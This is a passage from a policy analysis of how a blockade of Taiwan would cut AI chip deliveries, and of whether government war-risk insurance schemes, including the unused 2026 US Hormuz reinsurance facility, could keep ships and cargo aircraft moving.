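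The calculation holds only while tankers can reach Taiwan and aircraft can leave. A wafer that loses power halfway through production usually has to be scrapped, and a finished server rack stuck at a closed airport is of no use to its buyer until the airport reopens.

### Lost deliveries and installed chips

Accelerators already installed abroad would keep running after deliveries stopped, since they need electricity, cooling and spare parts but no further shipments from TSMC. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 accelerators, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been about 9% a year, but operators can clear many faults without replacing anything.

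The AI industry's main loss from a halt in deliveries would be its growth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimated in early 2026 that the world's installed AI computing capacity was doubling about every seven months. The table sets today's capacity at 1 and compares that trend with a complete halt in deliveries and with a case in which 10% of expected new capacity still arrives from plants outside Taiwan.

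| Months after deliveries stop | Capacity on trend | Share of trend if nothing arrives | Share of trend if 10% still arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 | 74% | 77% |
| 6 | 1.81 | 55% | 60% |
| 12 | 3.28 | 30% | 37% |

The trend might have slowed anyway for lack of power or money, so these shares overstate the gap somewhat. The count starts when the last stocks abroad have been installed, which could be a few months after the last flight. AI companies could respond by keeping old chips in service longer and moving capacity from training new models to serving customers. Chinese designers such as Huawei would lose less of their supply than Nvidia would, because SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes their chips.

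### How long recovery would take

No widely cited estimate gives the loss in accelerators or computing capacity, but several cover chips or the whole economy. The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated in 2021 that a one-year stoppage of Taiwan's contract chip plants would cost makers of electronic devices $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, replacing the plants elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Cancian thinks comparable plants could take a decade. The shorter estimate is for building capacity, and TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that the most advanced processes and their packaging would take longer.

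Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade without lethal force would put about $2 trillion of economic activity at risk in a year, around 2% of world output. It called this a minimum. Bloomberg's economists estimated the first-year cost at $5 trillion for a blockade that led to US sanctions, and $10 trillion for a war in which the United States fought. They expected Taiwan's economy to shrink by 12% in the blockade and 40% in the war. The 12% figure is hard to reconcile with the CSIS finding that electricity could fall to a fifth of its normal level, unless the blockade is short or lets fuel through.

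If the chip plants survived undamaged, restarting them would be much faster than building new ones. The best evidence comes from Texas, where a winter storm cut power to Samsung's Austin plant in February 2021. Production took about six weeks to return to normal, and the company lost some 71,000 wafers. After a similar restart, an advanced wafer would need three months in the factory and roughly another month for packaging and assembly into servers, so the first new accelerators would reach customers about five and a half months after the power returned. A three-month stoppage could therefore interrupt deliveries for more than eight months. Taiwan might take longer than that because dozens of plants would be competing for the same engineers and spare parts.

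### Could insurers halt the trade by themselves?

Tang argues that China "needs to make insurers hesitate" and that the rest would follow without a shot being fired. In this account, an inspection regime would lead the Joint War Committee to list the strait and the clubs to narrow their cover, and charters and loan agreements would then require owners to stay away. Tang's *Markets close strait before missiles fire*, a reprint of the same essay, adds that the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, compared with 33 kilometres for Hormuz, so ships near Taiwan would be farther from physical danger and financial calculations would matter more.

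Attacks had damaged at least nine vessels by 6 March, according to Insurance Journal's *Maritime Insurance Premiums Surge as Iran Conflict Widens* (2026), and traffic in the Gulf had collapsed before the clubs' cancellations took effect. The essay's main evidence is this collapse, which it wrongly says happened with no missiles fired.

The argument about distance also counts against the conclusion. If inspections put ships in little danger, insurers would expect few claims and compete to offer cheap cover, as they did for tankers without a Saudi connection in the Red Sea. So far the Chinese patrols have not even led to a listing. The published estimates of economic loss do not support Tang either, because they assume that trade stops, whatever the cause, and calculate the loss.

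A short gap in insurance cover for LNG tankers could still do serious damage. FDD (2025) points out that replacements would be hard to find because the world's tanker fleet is small and in high demand. In a five-day gap, about as long as the one in Hormuz in early March 2026, Taiwan would use nearly half of its stored gas, and the government might have to start rationing electricity before it knew whether the tankers were coming back.

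## Government insurance in place of private cover

A government can fill a gap in war-risk cover by insuring ships itself or by taking on part of the private insurers' risk. The United States announced such a programme for the Gulf in March 2026 and doubled it to $40 billion a month later. By November it had issued no policies, although tankers had returned to the Strait of Hormuz in large numbers. South Korea, Hong Kong and India set up much smaller pools. All these schemes were for ships, so none would help to fly AI accelerators out of Taiwan.

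### How the American facility works

On 3 March President Trump ordered the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that finances and insures private investment abroad, to insure Gulf shipping. He promised cover "at a very reasonable price" and navy escorts for tankers (Dyson, Jacobs and Ross 2026). The agency had reinsured war risks before but had never run an insurance business for ships, and it took more than a month to set one up. The dates below come from Bloomberg Law's *US Launches $20 Billion Reinsurance Plan to Ease Gulf Oil Trade* (2026), Insurance Journal and Maritime Professional's *DFC, Chubb Announce Additional Partners and Maritime Reinsurance Coverage* (2026).

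| Date | Days since the war began | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 3 | Trump orders DFC to insure shipping |
| 6 March | 6 | DFC announces $20 billion of reinsurance, for ships only |
| 11 March | 11 | DFC names the insurer Chubb as lead underwriter |
| 20 March | 20 | Chubb explains the structure and adds liability cover |
| 5 April | 36 | Six more insurers have joined and the total is $40 billion, but owners cannot yet apply |

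The owner of a $140 million tanker would first send DFC the names of the ship's owners, operator and lenders, and details of the crew and cargo. DFC and other agencies would check for sanctions and decide whether the ship was eligible. Chubb would then set the price and terms, issue the policy and handle any claim. The policy could cover the hull, the cargo and the owner's liabilities. Chubb (2026) announced that only ships transiting the strait could buy the cover, and "only under certain conditions". A month later its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, said that the programme depended on American naval convoys, and that a ship would have to buy the cover to join one.

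Under the split Greenberg described in Royal Gazette's *Greenberg* (2026), American insurers and the federal government would each pay half of the $140 million if the tanker sank. DFC put up $20 billion, and Chubb, Travelers, Liberty Mutual, Berkshire Hathaway, AIG, Starr and CNA provided the other $20 billion. The limit applied "on a rolling basis", which presumably means the same money could back another ship once the first had finished its voyage safely.

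Moody's called the lack of liability cover a deal-killer for most owners of tankers carrying crude, because a mine or drone could cause a spill that cost far more than the ship. JPMorgan estimated that full cover for 329 tankers in the region, including pollution and salvage, could require $352 billion, according to the insurance news service (Re)in Asia. That is about $1.07 billion a tanker, so $40 billion would fully cover only 37 at a time. If the programme insured only hulls worth $140 million each, the same sum would cover about 285. DFC could not have met JPMorgan's figure, because its legal limit for all its work is $205 billion, and it had used $51.5 billion of that by the end of 2025.

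### Why no ship used it

DFC confirmed in November that the programme remained unused (Ghosh, 2026, *Nine months into Iran war*). The American military was by then helping more than 30 ships a day through the strait, largely with route planning, surveillance and air cover. This evidently did not amount to the convoys on which the programme depended. Greenberg had told investors in April that those convoys had "yet to occur" and that the facility would earn premiums only once they did.

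The programme therefore has no price to compare with the market's. Insurance Business' *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (2026) put private rates at 3–8% of a ship's value in late June. American insurers were to carry half the risk and would presumably have charged close to the market rate for their share. Even if the government had charged nothing for its half, an owner would then have paid 1.5–4%, at least six times the pre-war rate.

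Analysts had doubted the plan from the start. On 5 March the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS expected it to have limited success in clearing the backlog of ships, because many owners would stay away while the strait was dangerous. Jon Werner, a lawyer quoted by Dyson and colleagues, said that the agency providing the insurance had little experience of paying claims, that its wording might not match an owner's other policies, and that its conditions could oblige ships to follow routes chosen by the US Navy.

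Schuler (2026), in *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled*, pointed out that, on Greenberg's account, the programme was never tested. Owners had no chance to reject it, so its lack of customers does not show that they would have refused cheap government cover. Private rates are better evidence. They reached about 5% ten days after DFC announced the first $20 billion, and up to 10% in late July with the full $40 billion in place. Werner had thought that government cover at pre-war prices might force private insurers to cut theirs, but no owner could take up the offer, so it put no such pressure on insurers.

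Chubb's private group with Lloyd's syndicates began offering cover in June alongside the government programme, according to Insurance Business' *Lloyd's, Chubb launch Hormuz war risk cover* (2026). Chubb evidently thought it could sell war cover profitably without the government's half.

### The Asian pools

Other governments had less ambitious aims. South Korea launched a 300 billion won ($197.5 million) pool in May 2026 to reduce costs for smaller Korean shipping companies, according to (Re)in Asia's *Korea launches marine war-risk pool for ships in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Small companies have few ships to spread a high premium across and little bargaining power with London underwriters.

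Five Hong Kong insurers back the city's pool, which provides up to $130 million of cover for shipowners in Hong Kong and mainland China. S&P Global reported that the pool had already covered ten mainland ships in the Gulf by the time its regulator described it as a possible cheaper alternative to the London market. China's good relations with Iran probably helped. Iran had exempted Chinese ships from its closure of the strait, so a small pool could insure them with less risk of a loss.

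Jain (2026), in *Indian gov mulls establishment of war-risk fund for ships*, reported in March that the Indian government was considering a fund to support insurers after foreign reinsurers had cancelled cover at short notice. By April it was discussing a fund of $1.5 billion, according to Wells (2026), in *India reportedly considering $1.5bn reinsurance fund for vessels travelling through conflict zones*. The Bharat Marine Pool, which the government established with two state-owned companies, GIC Re and New India Assurance, has only $100 million. It offers both insurance and reinsurance, according to India Seatrade News' *India Sets Up $100M 'Bharat Marine Pool' to Insure Ships*.

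Singapore's shipowners have had a war-risk mutual since 2015. A large protection and indemnity club manages it. Members' premiums fund the cover, and the mutual buys reinsurance, so it adds bargaining power but little new money. In 2025 Denmark proposed something closer to a permanent state insurer. The government would lend it 6 billion kroner ($910 million) to start, and premiums would repay the loan. Insurance Day's *Danish shipowners endorse plan for state-backed hull war risk insurer* reported that the insurer would begin work only if the commercial market collapsed.

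The last column shows how many LNG tankers worth $250 million each scheme could replace with all its money.

| Scheme | Size | Ships it is for | LNG tankers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $40 billion | Approved ships in Hormuz, and their cargo | 160 |
| India, proposed fund | $1.5 billion | Indian ships in conflict zones | 6 |
| Denmark, proposed | $910 million | The Danish shipping industry | 3 |
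| South Korea | $197.5 million | Smaller Korean companies | Less than 1 |
| Hong Kong | $130 million | Hong Kong and mainland owners | Less than 1 |
| India, existing pool | $100 million | Ships in war zones | Less than 1 |

The Asian pools can still be useful for insuring small ships or for providing one layer of cover alongside other insurers. Hong Kong's pool would be unlikely to cover a ship defying a Chinese blockade. In a quarantine, however, it could encourage compliance by offering cheap insurance to owners who accepted Chinese inspection.

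### American law on ships and aircraft

The United States already has a law for insuring merchant ships in war, separate from the DFC programme. Under *46 USC 53902* (OpenJurist), the Secretary of Transportation may, with the President's approval, provide insurance or reinsurance when American commerce at sea cannot get adequate cover on reasonable terms from insurers licensed in an American state. The power extends to cargo and, after a review of how the owner runs the ship, to foreign vessels, according to the statute book published by govinfo. The implementing regulations date from 2014 and were still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *War Risk Insurance*.

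This law's main test concerns the commerce of the United States, so a tanker taking American gas to Taiwan would easily qualify, but one taking Australian gas there would not. The law also appears to allow cover for some other voyages that serve national defence, but an owner would want a firmer promise before sending a ship into a quarantine.

Members of both houses of Congress have proposed to settle the point. The Senate bill, S.2722, would let the Secretary insure ships carrying energy, humanitarian supplies or other critical goods to Taiwan, or to another strategic partner under threat at sea. The Secretary would first consult the Secretaries of Defense and State and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to promote the energy security of Taiwan*. The bill would also waive the rule that insured ships must be available to the American government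 in wartime, a condition few Japanese or Greek owners would accept.

Representative Pat Harrigan introduced the House version, H.R. 7873, on 9 March 2026, while ships were stuck outside Hormuz. Fang (2026), in *Republican Lawmaker Introduces House Bill to Strengthen Taiwan's Energy Security*, reported that the bill combined the insurance with measures to increase LNG exports to Taiwan. The House had taken no further action by May, according to congress.wiki's *Taiwan Energy Security and Anti-Embargo Act of 2026* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

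The American government has less power to insure aircraft now than it had after the attacks of September 2001. The Federal Aviation Administration sold war cover to American airlines until December 2014, when Congress let that authority expire. A narrower programme continues for airlines flying under government contract. It charges no premium, but the agency that hires the aircraft must agree to reimburse any losses. An American agency could in principle hire freighters to collect chips from Taiwan and insure the aircraft this way, but an ordinary commercial flight from Taipei to Los Angeles would not qualify.

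### Taiwan's own arrangements

Taiwan does not appear to have a public scheme that reinsures merchant ships against war. Its recent reforms concern ordinary liability insurance. Its ports may turn away ships without an acceptable insurer, although an owner can instead pay a deposit and submit a policy. The transport ministry recognised 47 insurers and found that 96.7% of vessels already met the standard, according to The Maritime Executive's *Taiwan to Review Ship P&I Coverage and Expand Patrols to Protect Ports*. In a crisis, the ministry would have to ensure that the rule did not exclude ships insured by a new government scheme.

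After September 2001, Taiwan's government promised a $50 million guarantee to back airlines' war insurance, then withdrew it when the market recovered, according to World Insurance Report's *Taiwan slams war charges*. The AI racks on one full freighter would now be worth more than twice that amount.

### Promising cover before a crisis

The CSIS war-game team recommended preparing government cover for Taiwan's ships and aircraft. Tang goes further, arguing that announcing such cover in advance would help deter China. A standing American promise to reinsure ships would let private insurers keep offering cover even if Chinese inspections made them nervous. China would then have to seize or attack ships to drive shipping away, and could no longer present its actions as routine policing.

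Tang proposes that commercial insurers keep providing ordinary cover and that the American guarantee take effect only when the risk exceeds what they can bear. The ships would sail in designated corridors for energy and humanitarian supplies, and the US Seventh Fleet would rehearse the procedures with insurers every year. Tang thinks a guarantee issued early would provoke China less than one improvised during a crisis, because Beijing would already know what to expect.

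The American programme for Hormuz supports the case for preparing early. Chubb became lead underwriter on day 11 of the war, liability cover followed on day 20, and shipowners were still waiting to apply on day 36. Taiwan's gas would last only about 11 days without deliveries, so a government that started drafting a scheme on the first day of a blockade would not have it ready until after power cuts had begun.

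Britain adopted a government war-risk insurance scheme on the day it entered the First World War in 1914. It could do so at once because a committee had finished the plan that spring. The state took on 80% of the war risk for ships in the owners' mutual clubs and insured cargo directly. British merchant ships largely kept sailing, helped by the scheme but also in large part by the strength of the Royal Navy.

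Speed would matter most in the days when underwriters are unsure what is happening and owners are still willing to sail. Tang goes further, claiming that Gulf experience confirms government guarantees can reopen a sea lane. But the Hormuz programme did not reopen one, and the record of Operation Earnest Will in the 1980s offers only weak support. A guarantee also would not stop a ship's master from giving in to pressure and letting Chinese inspectors aboard, which Tang acknowledges is the plan's most serious flaw. The ship would be undamaged and the insurer would owe nothing, but China would have established control over the voyage.

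The two halves of the proposal also need different degrees of secrecy. Tang advises Taiwan to agree terms privately with Lloyd's syndicates and the clubs to avoid provoking Beijing, but an American promise can deter China only if Chinese leaders know about it and believe it.

### What a fund would have to pay

Taiwan receives about one LNG tanker a day. At $250 million per tanker and $56 million per cargo of gas, thirty tankers and their cargoes are worth $9.2 billion a month. FDD counts just over 100 port entries and departures a day for all trade. If this includes both the arrival and departure of each ship, about 1,500 ships call in a month, worth $75 billion at an average of $50 million each. Taiwan imported roughly $40 billion of goods a month in 2025. If half of that came by sea, ships and cargo together would be worth about $95 billion.

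The table gives a month's losses at two rates, 1% and 40%. Even 1% of ships sinking would be far worse than the Red Sea campaign. The 40% rate is the CSIS figure for a blockade with submarines and mines and no American escorts.

| What the fund insures for a month | Value | 1% of ships sink | 40% of ships sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 LNG tankers and their gas | $9.2 billion | $0.09 billion | $3.7 billion |
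| 1,500 ships and their cargo | $95 billion | $0.95 billion | $38 billion |

A fund the size of the American one could cover the LNG tankers for nearly 11 months at the higher loss rate, but all of Taiwan's sea trade for only about a month. A government might therefore insure gas first. CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts Taiwan's crude oil reserve at 140 days, far longer than its gas would last. Liability cover would also cost less for gas than for crude, because LNG that escapes from a damaged ship boils away.

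At a 40% loss rate, shipping would probably stop before the fund ran out of money. About 600 ships of all kinds would be sunk every month, including 12 LNG tankers with crews of about 30 each. No owner would keep sending ships, and few crews would go. The fund's size matters more in a milder campaign, where losses are rare enough that owners would accept the danger if their losses were covered.

Taiwan also has no LNG tankers of its own. In 2024 Japanese-owned ships delivered 36% of its gas, Greek ships 13%, and Qatari and Chinese ships 10% each, according to FDD. A guarantee would work only if foreign owners agreed to sail, and China could threaten their other business. A Greek company that earns much of its income carrying cargo to China might refuse a voyage to Taiwan even if Washington insured the ship for free. China buys three times as much LNG from Qatar as Taiwan does, and four times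 as much from Australia, so it could put pressure on the sellers as well.

### The risk of being drawn into a war

Each claim would cost the guarantor money and give it another reason to protect the next ship, though paying for a sunk ship does not oblige a government to fight. The Hormuz programme's rules tied the insurance to convoys. FDD, which favours escorts for Taiwan, acknowledges that the American naval response in the Red Sea drew Washington into a conflict with the Houthis. Putting a tanker under the American flag would go further, because an attack on it could count as an attack on the United States. Advocates think this would deter China, but if China attacked anyway, it could draw the United States into the conflict.

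Fighting between American and Chinese forces could also end the private insurers' half of a shared programme. If that half contained the five-powers clause, the insurers would withdraw when the fighting began, and the government would have to carry the whole risk or let the cover lapse. A scheme intended for Taiwan would need to settle in advance who would carry the risk, and private insurers would probably charge very high premiums to stay.

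### Air cargo

The American, Korean and Hong Kong facilities cover ships or goods on ships, as the Taiwan bills would, and the Danish proposal would cover ships' hulls. None would pay for an aircraft or for accelerators destroyed on board. Airlines generally cannot fly without war cover for the plane and their liabilities, so a scheme for AI hardware would have to cover both before adding the cargo.

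A rolling government fund for air freight would not need to be very large. Taiwan exported $80 billion of electronics and computing products in October 2026, or at most $2.6 billion a day. Flights to the United States take less than a day, so the fund would seldom cover more than a day's exports at once. Adding $3 billion for twenty freighters at $150 million each brings the total to less than a sixth of the Hormuz facility, excluding liabilities to passengers and people on the ground.

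Such a fund would be most useful if insurers withdrew while the airspace was still open, as could happen during a coast guard quarantine. A scheme prepared beforehand could replace the airlines' cover before the seven-day notice period ended. It would not help once missiles were landing near Taoyuan airport.
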